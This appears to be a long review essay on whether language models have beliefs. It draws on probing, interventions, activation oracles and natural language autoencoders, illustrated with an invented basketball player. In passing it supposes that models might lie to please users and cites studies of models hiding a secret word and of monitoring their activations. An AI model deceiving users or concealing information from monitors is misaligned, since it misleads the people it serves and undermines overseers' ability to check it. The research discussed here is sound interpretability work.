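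Their four criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to think of that state as a belief.

Accuracy requires a probe's readings to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. The idea is that true beliefs should be part of the explanation for a model's success. If the readings are yes-or-no verdicts, a researcher can count the correct ones. If they are probabilities, she can use a measure such as the Brier score. This gives a reading of x a penalty of (1 − x)² if the statement is true and x² if it is false. Someone who thinks the statement has probability p expects a penalty of

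p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

which is smallest when x = p. The best strategy is therefore to report the probability she really has in mind.

To measure a probe's accuracy, researchers need statements whose truth is settled, which rules out claims like "humans have free will". But among settled statements, truth often coincides with other properties, such as being both true and easy to check online. For example, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negations. A probe can therefore be accurate on one dataset without having found a belief.

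We should judge accuracy over the whole representation, because requiring every item to be accurate would make false beliefs impossible, and Herrmann and Levinstein eventually want to detect those as well. Suppose a truth probe is right about 950 out of 1,000 well-known facts, and "She plays baseball" is one of the statements it gets wrong. The representation is still accurate overall, and this false association could be a false belief.

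Coherence requires a probe's readings to be consistent with each other. Contrast-consistent search already looks for one kind of coherence, between a statement and its negation. A coherent probe should also give the same reading to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should work on statements joined by "and" or "or". As with contrast-consistent search, researchers can test for coherence without knowing the answers, even for questions like whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd.

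Coherence alone is not enough to identify a model's beliefs, as Farquhar and colleagues proved for contrast-consistent search. For example, what most people in the West believe may also form a fairly consistent set.

An inert false association could be coherent or incoherent. If the probe labels "Her only sport is baseball" true and "Her only sport is basketball" false, its readings are consistent, though wrong. If it labels both true, the readings conflict. But people also hold some conflicting beliefs, so one conflict doesn't disqualify the whole representation.

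Uniformity requires the same way of reading truth to work across subjects. Researchers can test this by checking whether a probe trained on one subject works on others, as Marks and Tegmark's did. Without uniformity, a probe is little help on questions whose answers nobody can check. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth differently for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single state that represents truth.

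Whether a stray association meets the uniformity criterion depends on which probe reads it. A probe for people's sports does not cover cities or numbers, so its reading alone does not meet the criterion. But if "baseball" also shifts the activation along a general truth direction, far enough for the truth probe to accept "She plays baseball", the false reading comes from a representation that may be uniform.

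Finally, use requires the model to draw on the representation as it would on a belief when it produces its output. In a test of this kind, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the truth direction, and the model then treated true statements as false. Similarly, if a researcher reverses a model's reading of "umbrellas help keep people dry" and the model stops recommending umbrellas for keeping dry, it was probably using that reading.

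Whether a model uses a belief is harder to test than whether it uses grammatical information. If a researcher changes the activation on "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". But the effects of a belief depend on what else is going on in the model. For example, true beliefs help both a model that tries to inform and one that tries to deceive, but the two will say different things.

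An inert false association fails the use criterion by definition, because that criterion depends on what the model does with the information. It can pass the other three because they concern only how often the probe's readings are right, whether they agree with one another and how far they extend.

On this view, there is no sharp line between inert associations and beliefs, because use is a matter of degree. Suppose removing the association with "baseball" raises the probability of the answer "basketball" from 97% to 99%. The association is then slightly belief-like because it makes a small difference, even though the model's most likely answer stays the same.

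### What counts as using information

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out a more exact test, though for representation in general rather than belief. Under this test, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent it.

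A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher changes an activation so that probes for the property become less certain while the readings of probes for other properties barely change. Ideally, she checks this with every successful probe that might read the information the way later layers do. The model uses the information if its output then gets worse in the way she expects.

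Harding illustrates the last condition with a model continuing "the man with the children". Before the change, the model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it was using information about whether the subject is singular or plural, removing that information might bring both to 50%. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the model may be doing worse at its task, but it is still choosing the singular, so the change must have interfered with something else.

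Harding also has a test for whether an activation misrepresents a property. Suppose a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the activation represents "waltzes" as a verb. She changes the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If her suspicion is right, the model should become more likely to accept the sentence.

An inert false association doesn't count as a misrepresentation by this test. Replacing "baseball" with "basketball" can't improve the model's answers, because they were already right and didn't depend on the association. This result is closer to Millikan's conclusion than to Stich's, although Harding intends the framework to be compatible with several theories of representation.

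Critics of the use requirement can object that a model uses almost everything in its activations for something. Transformers typically rescale an activation vector by its overall size before each block processes it. If "baseball" makes the vector slightly longer, the rescaling makes everything else in it slightly smaller, and the output probabilities may change a little. If any such effect counted as use, very few associations would be inert, so the requirement would exclude almost none of them.

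The reply is that the use has to fit the content. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares using a map of Toronto to find one's way around with using it to soak up spilled milk. Only the first use depends on what the map shows about the city's streets. The effect of rescaling is like soaking up milk, because any other addition of the same size in an equally unrelated direction would have much the same effect. Replacing "baseball" with "tennis" can distinguish the two kinds of effect more clearly than removing "baseball" can.

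Yetman recommends making Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion more precise. The state should be part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour, and the behaviour should concern whatever the state represents and persist when circumstances change slightly.

Yetman also objects to Harding's tying representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps its owner get from any part of the city to any other, which is part of why it is useful to say that she has a map. The disagreement matters when a model uses an association in one setting but not another. If "baseball" has no effect on the model's answers to direct questions about the player but affects the stories it writes about her, then on Harding's account the model can represent her as a baseball player for one task and not for the other. On Yetman's account, both tasks are evidence about the same representation.

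Even a use that fits the content may not be the kind of use that belief requires. Suppose the model never says that the player's sport is baseball, but does say that people often mistake her for a baseball player. Replacing "baseball" with "tennis" in the association changes this to "a tennis player". The model is using the association in a way that fits its content, but isn't treating it as true.

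Hofweber and colleagues distinguish beliefs from other representations by what counts as getting them right. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a head chef when you aren't. They argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, even if it represents the world, because its internal states only have to help with prediction. Further training that rewards truthful answers can turn some of these states into beliefs.

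On this account too, an inert false association is unlikely to count as a belief. Training of this kind rewards or penalises a model's answers. If an association affects none of those answers, training does not preserve it for being true or correct it for being false.

### Do language models meet the criteria?

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on individual attention heads, the separate units within an attention block.

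Large models did well on accuracy, and steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate. When the training data were diverse, the truth directions were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. This suggests that narrow training data may explain some of probes' earlier failures to transfer between subjects. The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads.

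These findings support the claim that large models have states that work somewhat like beliefs. But they concern whole directions, and a model can use a direction without using every association that lies along it. Suppose a researcher steers the model along a truth direction while it processes 1,000 statements, and its answers change for 900 of them. The direction clearly affects the model's answers, but "She plays baseball" could be among the 100 statements for which the answer stayed the same.

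Even if steering changes the model's answer about the player, the original association may still be inert. The researcher chooses how strongly to steer and at which tokens. The original association may be much weaker than the steering, or it may be at a token from which no later attention head copies it.

Herrmann and Levinstein apply their four criteria to a representation as a whole, and accuracy makes sense only on that scale. But if we also judge use on that scale, an inert false association can pass all four criteria as one of the errors in a representation that is mostly accurate, reasonably coherent, uniform and generally useful to the model. To exclude it, we have to test use separately for each association.

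There is a good reason to treat the two criteria differently. A believer can be wrong about one thing and right about most others, so a single error shouldn't rule out belief. It is harder to see why a state that has no effect should count as a belief just because similar states have effects. People have beliefs they rarely use, but these would normally affect what they say if the subject came up. Stich gives the example of a woman who isn't thinking about her mother's maiden name until someone asks for it, which brings to mind a belief she had all along. The inert association has no effect even when someone asks the model about the player's sport.

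To test whether the model believes that this player plays baseball, a researcher therefore has to change only this association and keep the rest of the activation as close to the original as possible. If the model still gives the same answers about the player with the same probabilities, that is evidence that it doesn't hold the belief, even if it uses the truth direction for almost everything else. The evidence is not conclusive, because such interventions can give misleading results.

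## The view that behaviour decides, and the view that there is no belief to find

On the third view, reading a model's activations cannot settle what the model believes, even if an intervention confirms that the model uses the information found there. Some philosophers hold this view because they take belief to be a broad pattern of behaviour. Others hold it because they doubt that language models can have beliefs.

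### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defends a dispositional theory, on which believing something means tending to act and react as a believer would. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so when asked, refuse to wear them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. These tendencies hold only if other things are equal, since she may keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings. According to Schwitzgebel, the belief is nothing more than this pattern, just as being an extravert is nothing more than tending to behave and feel as extraverts do.

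The theory also covers the reverse case, in which someone's brain is as similar as possible to that of a person who hates plaid dungarees, but she has no tendency to avoid them, criticise them or agree with people who do. Schwitzgebel thinks this person doesn't find them hideous, whatever is in her brain. An inert false association is similar. A probe reads "baseball" from the basketball player's name, but the model has none of the tendencies that go with believing she plays baseball.

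Schwitzgebel's main reason is practical. We care what people believe because we want to know what they will do, feel and conclude, so a hidden state that changes none of these is not what we are asking about.

He also thinks that full belief involves conscious experience, which language models may lack, so he defines a substitute called "belief\*". A model has a belief\* if it:

- consistently states the claim when asked about it
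- often states it when it is relevant to something else
- rarely denies it or professes ignorance
- draws the obvious conclusions from it
- keeps doing all this unless it meets new evidence.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron but ended with the correct answer, cobalt. A model that wavers like this has no belief\* on the matter. But he found that models' answers were very stable on common knowledge, such as the capital of France.

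Interpretationism, which the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended, gives a similar result. It holds that a system believes whatever we have to ascribe to it to make the best sense of its behaviour. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Suppose a model has to buy equipment for the player from a shopping site, and it orders basketball shoes. We can explain this by saying that it wants to carry out the task and believes she plays basketball, and adding a belief that she plays baseball would explain nothing further.

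In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. That may be so, but even under interpretationism, an inert false association is not a belief.

### Behaviour that nobody has tested

A disposition concerns what something would do, so a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. This creates a difficulty for the behavioural view because, as in the two-coordinate example, an association can be inert on all ordinary prompts while the model is already disposed to answer a few rare ones wrongly.

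How much this matters depends on how much of the model's behaviour the untested situations make up. If "baseball" would appear only when someone misspelled the player's name in one particular way, the model would have one odd tendency among thousands of normal ones, and it would still believe that she plays basketball. But suppose the model would regularly buy her baseball gloves when acting as an agent that books tickets and buys equipment, a role in which nobody has tested it. It would then have no robust pattern either way, even though the researcher's tests would have suggested a clear belief that she plays basketball. Schwitzgebel treats mixed patterns like this as in-between cases, where neither "believes" nor "doesn't believe" is quite right.

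Counting only observed behaviour would avoid this result, but then a researcher could change what a model believes just by trying a new prompt, although nothing in the model had changed. Counting the response to every possible prompt doesn't work either, because a model will say almost anything given the right prompt. A model that says "baseball" after being told to pretend she plays it has not revealed a belief. The condition that other things be equal excludes this prompt, but deciding which others it excludes takes judgement.

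Someone who holds the behavioural view can therefore still use probes and interventions, even though they deny that an internal state could be a belief. If a researcher finds an attention head that would copy "baseball" to the final token under certain conditions, she has a reason to test the model under those conditions. Schwitzgebel accepts that internal architecture matters to the extent that it supports the behaviour we care about.

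### Should research start from behaviour or from internals?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that research should start from behaviour. They criticise a common method in which researchers list the typical features of belief, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria, and look for an internal state that has them. Their argument has five steps:

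1. To show that an internal state is a belief, researchers have to rule out other kinds of state with similar features.
2. Acceptance is one such state. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing the defence. Like beliefs, acceptances can affect predictions, occur across many subjects and be fairly consistent with one another.
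3. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptances vary with what is at stake.
4. To tell the two apart, researchers therefore have to vary the evidence and the stakes, and observe the model in many contexts.
5. Current probing methods are too coarse for this, because they mostly sort statements into true and false.

Friedman and Duede conclude that probing alone cannot establish what a model believes, and that researchers should first study how it behaves in varied settings.

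The argument is a good reason to vary the context, but a weaker reason to prefer behaviour to activations. A researcher could run a truth probe on "This drug is safe" in one prompt where a mistake would be harmless and in another where it could kill a patient. If the reading changed when only the stakes differed, that would suggest acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for this test would be a research task in itself, but that practical difficulty doesn't make the test impossible.

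A separate argument for studying behaviour first comes from neuroscience. Krakauer and colleagues observed in 2017 that nobody would discover flight by examining an ostrich feather. Biologists need to know that birds fly by flapping their wings before they can ask what feathers contribute. Similarly, a researcher needs some idea of what a belief about someone's sport would lead a model to do before she can tell which activations matter. This is a reason to study behaviour first, but studying internals can still add a lot.

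Friedman and Duede also point out that people can use a model's behaviour to answer practical questions without settling whether the model has beliefs. In an experiment by Geng and colleagues, models gave their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both their stated views and their choices shifted after they debated a question or read about it. Anyone who deploys a model can use this finding without deciding whether the views were beliefs.

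Friedman and Duede therefore offer a method rather than a theory of belief like Schwitzgebel's, though they remark that a mind with a whole truth direction it never used would be very unlike ours. They also accept that a finding in one context may not hold in another, so their method cannot show that an association is inert everywhere.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more hopeful about internals. He proposes a long-term project called thought logging, which would produce a running record of what an AI system believes, wants, intends and so on. In his example of a chess program, the log shows the goal of winning and a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win.

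Chalmers would allow almost any evidence for the log, including the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. He would add facts about the system's environment where they matter, since what a state refers to may depend on what it is connected to. Behaviour is part of this evidence, but he follows David Lewis, who allowed all the physical facts about a person, rather than Davidson, who tried to work out people's beliefs from behaviour alone.

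On this approach, a probe that reads "baseball" from the player's name provides very little of what the log requires. A belief is an attitude to a whole claim, and the player and baseball could both be present in the activation because the model represents that she doesn't play baseball. Feng and colleagues partly addressed this problem by combining a probe for names and a probe for countries with a third that detects which name goes with which country. Together, the probes could recover claims such as "Greg lives in Italy". But even a complete claim might be something the model is only supposing or is trying to make true.

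To show that a model believes a claim, Chalmers looks for evidence that the model uses the claim, as well as evidence from probes. One of his examples is a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When researchers changed an activation so that a black piece read as white, the model chose moves that suited a white piece. Chalmers considers this stronger evidence than the probe's reading alone.

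He also thinks that a model consistently giving the same answer suggests that it believes that answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Someone keeping a log by these principles would probably record that the model believes the player plays basketball. They would have no good reason to record a belief that the player plays baseball, because the association has no use and the model's answers consistently go against it.

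In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein combine the two approaches by requiring both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models have internal representations but consider the evidence for dispositions to act inconclusive. An inert false association might count as a representation on some of the theories they discuss, but it contributes nothing to the model's dispositions, so it is not a belief.

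Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs to models is that small changes to a prompt can greatly change the response. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its shifting answers are evidence of lying. We would need evidence of what the model believes apart from what it says in any one conversation to support the second reply.

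### Beliefs that guide only some tasks

People can also seem to believe different things in different situations. In 1982, Lewis wrote that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but he had relied on different ones at different times. On Lewis's account, his beliefs were fragmented, meaning they formed separate groups that each guided only part of what he did.

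Andy Egan argued in 2008 that fragmentation can be useful. If our senses sometimes give us false beliefs automatically, keeping beliefs in separate groups stops an error from spreading to the rest. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo (2021) describe a fragmented mind by specifying what information is available for each task. For example, someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt", yet immediately agree that "dreamt" is one. The models that Calderon and colleagues tested could likewise often use a fact in one task but not recall it in another.

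If beliefs are fragmented, "the model believes she plays baseball" is incomplete until we specify a task. Suppose the model answers "basketball" when asked about her sport, but suggests a baseball glove when asked for a birthday present for her. The baseball association affects the model's choice of present but is inert when it answers direct questions. Schwitzgebel might call this an in-between case, but fragmentation lets us say more definitely that when choosing presents the model believes she plays baseball, and when answering questions it believes she plays basketball.

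This verdict could become too easy to reach, because we could explain any mistake by inventing a belief for the task in which it occurred. One odd present may be a slip. To count as a belief even for this task, the association should have the usual effects of a belief there. For example, the model might also suggest tickets to a baseball game and explain that she would enjoy them because of her sport. An association that affects no task does not count as a belief on this view either.

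Fragmentation also limits what an attribute probe can show. If the player's name comes before the request, the model computes the activation on her name without any information about what the user will ask. A probe on that activation will therefore read "baseball" equally well whether the user then asks about her sport or about a present. We cannot learn from the probe which of these tasks the model will use the association in.

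### Is there a believer at all?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, question whether a model has beliefs for a probe to find. A language model learns to continue text by many people, so it can produce the words of many characters. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre. A chatbot plays a helpful assistant, but with another prompt it could play a villain. We can talk about the character's beliefs, as we can about Hamlet's, without ascribing them to the model. They describe the model as "role-play all the way down", by which they mean that there is no true voice behind the characters.

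Shanahan and colleagues' main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object normally picks one and sticks to it, but a model can answer every question consistently without having picked anything. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Searching the model for an object it had already picked would therefore have been a mistake. Shanahan and colleagues think a model likewise never fully commits to a single character.

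They apply this to false statements too. Suppose a model finished training before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and says that France are the champions. On their account, the model is playing a knowledgeable person from before the final, who would believe this, but the model doesn't literally believe it. If even false information that shapes a model's answers is not one of the model's beliefs, an inert false association is not one either. At most, it is information that some character might draw on, and it would no longer be inert for prompts that produced that character.

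In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that his point is about how to use the word "belief", not about what models really are. The word best fits creatures that find things out and adjust what they do. For example, a person who is asked whether a pot is full can go and look. Shanahan thinks the word becomes more appropriate as developers give models cameras, tools and bodies. By this standard, the case against ascribing beliefs is weaker for today's models, which can search the web, run code and revise a plan when a test fails.

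The best reply to the role-play argument is that many models answer stably by default. If a user regenerates the answer to "What is the capital of France?" a hundred times, a good assistant will answer "Paris" every time, unlike in the game of twenty questions. Shanahan and colleagues treat low variation across repeated answers as a sign that a character is speaking in good faith. They also limit their argument to models that have not been further trained as assistants, and accept that such training may blur the distinction between the model and its characters. If developers train a model to play one character in almost every conversation, that character's stable answers are a reasonable guide to what the model believes. This is the idea behind "default belief", meaning what a model consistently says as its ordinary assistant self when it has no incentive to lie.

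The evidence on stability is mixed. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, treated belief purely as a matter of consistent answers. They asked models about sets of three claims, such as that birds have wings, that a blackbird is a bird and that blackbirds have wings. A model that accepted the first two but denied the third counted as incoherent. Models could be consistently accurate and coherent on these questions, though training one small model, Mistral-7B, to follow instructions did not change its scores. In other tests, models' truthfulness was steady in some contexts, but in others it mirrored the truthfulness of their earlier answers in the conversation.

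Unstable answers do not prove that a model has no beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes the argument from instability as an attempt to undercut one reason for thinking that models have minds, but undercutting that reason would not show that they lack minds.

Even if the answers are stable, it isn't obvious who or what holds the belief. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we interact with something tied to a particular conversation, not with the model as a whole. He ascribes "quasi-beliefs" to it, which are states that let us interpret it as a believer, whether or not it is one. Keeling and Street (2026) defend the possibility that the characters a model plays have minds in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) points out that these possibilities are hard to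 test, because playing a believer well means behaving much like one.

For the basketball player, it makes little difference whether the believer is the model, the conversation or the assistant character. All three give the same answer about her sport, and none acts as if she plays baseball. The distinction matters more for a probe, because the same network produces every character, and its activations may contain information about what several of them would say. To treat a probe's reading as the assistant's belief, a researcher has to show that it matches what the assistant consistently says and does, and the reading of "baseball" does not.

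## Do models carry associations they do not use?

The basketball player whose name also carries "baseball" is an invented example. To find a real one, a researcher would have to show that the association is in the model, that it is false and that the model doesn't use it. Even the first is hard to show, because a probe can learn the association from its training labels, and a tool that describes activations in words can produce one that isn't in the model.

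### Associations that come from the probe

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on sentences about a few hundred athletes, then tests it on new sentences about the same people. The probe could do well by memorising each athlete's sport during training, even if the activations identified the athlete but contained nothing about sport.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this problem. They worked with linguistic properties such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build a control task in two steps. First, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label. Then she relabels the whole dataset, so that each word has the same random label wherever it occurs. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can predict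 them only by learning which word goes with which label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The control task would assign each athlete a random sport. If the probe scored 95% on the real sports and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and we would learn little about the model from a reading of "baseball". If it scored 30% on the random sports, memorisation could not explain most of its success.

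Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that identified parts of speech about as accurately. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes selectivity as a measure, arguing that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label.

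*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task with randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested it was the most selective. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task must be due to the probe alone. Activations carry the identity of the word, which is what the control task requires.

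Researchers still use control tasks, and can design them to rule out a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's position. The control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC averaged 0.263 higher than the control probes' in a Qwen model and 0.284 higher in a LLaMA model, so the real probes were detecting more than position.

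A control task doesn't rule out every way a probe can introduce a false association. Suppose most of the Dominican athletes in a probe's training data play baseball. The probe may learn to read "baseball" from whatever part of the activation represents "Dominican". It will then do well on athletes it has never seen and badly on randomly assigned sports, so its selectivity will be high. But when it reads "baseball" from the name of a Dominican basketball player, the model may contain only the true information that she is Dominican, with the probe supplying the association with baseball.

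### Tools that describe activations in words

A probe can detect only the property it was trained on. Some newer tools describe an activation in ordinary language, so they could in principle reveal an association that nobody thought to look for. But their descriptions contain many false claims, including claims about text that the model has just read.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic describes two kinds of training task. In one, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text that produced an activation has a positive tone. In the other, it predicts the text that came before or after the token the activation came from.

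This training can teach an oracle to guess. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an earlier training set includes detailed questions about a prompt whose answers may not be in the activations. An oracle that has to answer anyway does best by giving a plausible answer. Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, found that oracles gave vague answers and, when pushed to be specific, gave confident but made-up ones. In a post on the same work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, they classed 49.4% of answers as generic. Some apparent successes came from paraphrasing nearby text.

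Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, measured accuracy on a task with known answers. Each of their target models had learned a secret word that it hinted at but never wrote, and an oracle had to name the word from the activations. The four oracles were right on 17% to 65% of samples. Asking an oracle how confident it was didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked better, giving the right answer a score of 75% and the wrong one 10%.

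Natural language autoencoders work without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a written description z, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training makes the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction as small as possible:

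loss = ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The loss depends on how much a description as a whole helps the reconstructor, not on whether each claim in it is true. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source the text didn't mention, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They split each description into claims and had an AI judge compare each claim with the source text. The judge found that the text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims. For example, one text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names. A second AI judge that saw only the descriptions still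 answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, with 79–86% accuracy.

The unsupported claims could still reflect unused associations, because a model retrieves many related attributes when it processes a name, and most of them are not in the text. If a description of the basketball player's activation mentions baseball, the verbalizer may have produced a false detail, or it may have picked up the kind of stray association the researcher is looking for. Comparing the description with the text can't distinguish these two cases.

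In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions of a Qwen-2.5-7B model's activations, changed each one to a false alternative, and checked whether the reconstruction of the activation got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But probes on the same model also recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject. Dingeto concludes that most of the missing details are absent from the activation. On that evidence, an unexpected detail in a description is more likely to be made up than to reflect something in the activation.

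Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar gap between subject and detail. He used the reconstructor to compare a true description of an activation with descriptions of activations from other conversations, and the true one scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the true one scored higher only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The second result comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance.

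### Which claims to trust

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sort claims by two signs of reliability. Claims about the theme of a text, such as that it concerns Korean history, are right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are right more often than claims that appear once. Deleting a true claim from a description also usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this is a weaker sign because the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

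By these standards, a specific claim that appears only once, such as "baseball" in a single description of the player's name, deserves little trust. It would deserve more if it recurred across many tokens. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their rules only on claims about the input text, which they could check, and not on claims about what the model is thinking, such as the claim that it holds an unused association. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related point about their case studies, arguing that independent experiments can confirm that some internal state exists without confirming the verbalizer's description of it.

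Further training can reduce the false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, but they became vague when the same training ran for longer. The judge could only score claims that the text confirms or contradicts, so this does not directly check associations that the text never mentions.

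Another result in the same study better supports the idea that activations hold unused information. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of a student writing in English. They worded each question in 32 ways and gave the model either the text or only descriptions of four to eight activations from its own processing of the text. The model did better with the descriptions for almost every wording. It therefore seems to have encoded information about the author while reading that it did not use when asked directly.

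A verbalizer is a capable language model, so results like this may reflect its own inferences. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) shows that on some earlier tests, a model given the input text could do as well without the activations. Bazzani and Mossing's comparison is stronger because the model did worse with the text. But it doesn't establish that the information went unused. An author's age affects which words come next, so a model may use it constantly for prediction and still be unable to state it.

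### A copy that the model ignores

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) provides the clearest case of unused information. It examines how a model processes text about several characters in a row, as in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." The activations on the words about Alice encode that she is tall. The activations on the words about Bob encode that he is cool, but they also contain a second copy of Alice's trait. The model uses this copy for some questions but not for others.

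To find the copies, Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 10,000 prompts, each introducing eight characters. Every character had one of 15 traits, such as brave, patient or organised, and a four-sentence description that implied the trait. They ran the prompts through Qwen3-32B and recorded the activation at layer 45 of 64 at the end of each sentence.

An ordinary linear probe looks for a trait along one set of directions. Bogdan and Lindsey suspected that the model writes "tall" along one direction when the current character is tall and along another when the previous character was. They therefore built a probe with several sets of directions, which they call slots. For an activation h, a character e and slots numbered k, the probe computes

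slot weights for e: α = softmax(Rₑᵀh)

trait scores from slot k: zₖ = Wₖᵀh

predicted trait of e: p = softmax(Σₖ αₖzₖ)

The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each Wₖ is a linear classifier that scores every trait, and all characters share these classifiers. Each character has its own router, Rₑ, which sets the weight on each slot. On the words about Bob, his router can put its weight on a slot for the current character and Alice's router on a slot for the previous one. The probe can then read "cool" for Bob and "tall" for Alice from the same activation.

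Bogdan and Lindsey trained the probe's classifiers and routers together on 80% of the prompts, without specifying what each slot should represent, and tested it on the rest. Across all characters and positions, its accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing among 15 traits. The average is this low because most characters fade from the activations once the text has moved on. The probe was almost perfect for the current character and did well for the previous one.

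One slot specialised in the current character and another in the previous one. Their weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so the two copies of "tall" lie in nearly perpendicular directions. Accuracy on Llama-3.3-70B showed a similar jump when the probe gained a second slot. Simpler probes, each trained for one character and one position, showed the same pattern, which suggests that the multi-slot design didn't create it.

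### What the model uses the copy for

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether Qwen3-32B uses the second copy. They gave the model lists of six characters, with a short sentence about each. One list introduced Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine, in that order, and described Alice as tall, Bob as cool and Carol as funny. Each experiment had 200 trials.

In one experiment, Bogdan and Lindsey asked a model whether anyone in a list was tall. In the prompt under test, Alice was funny and the answer was no. A second prompt was identical except that Alice was tall. When they copied the activations on Alice's sentence from the second prompt into the first, the model shifted towards "yes". Copying the activations on Bob's sentence, which carry the information that the previous character is tall, had virtually no effect.

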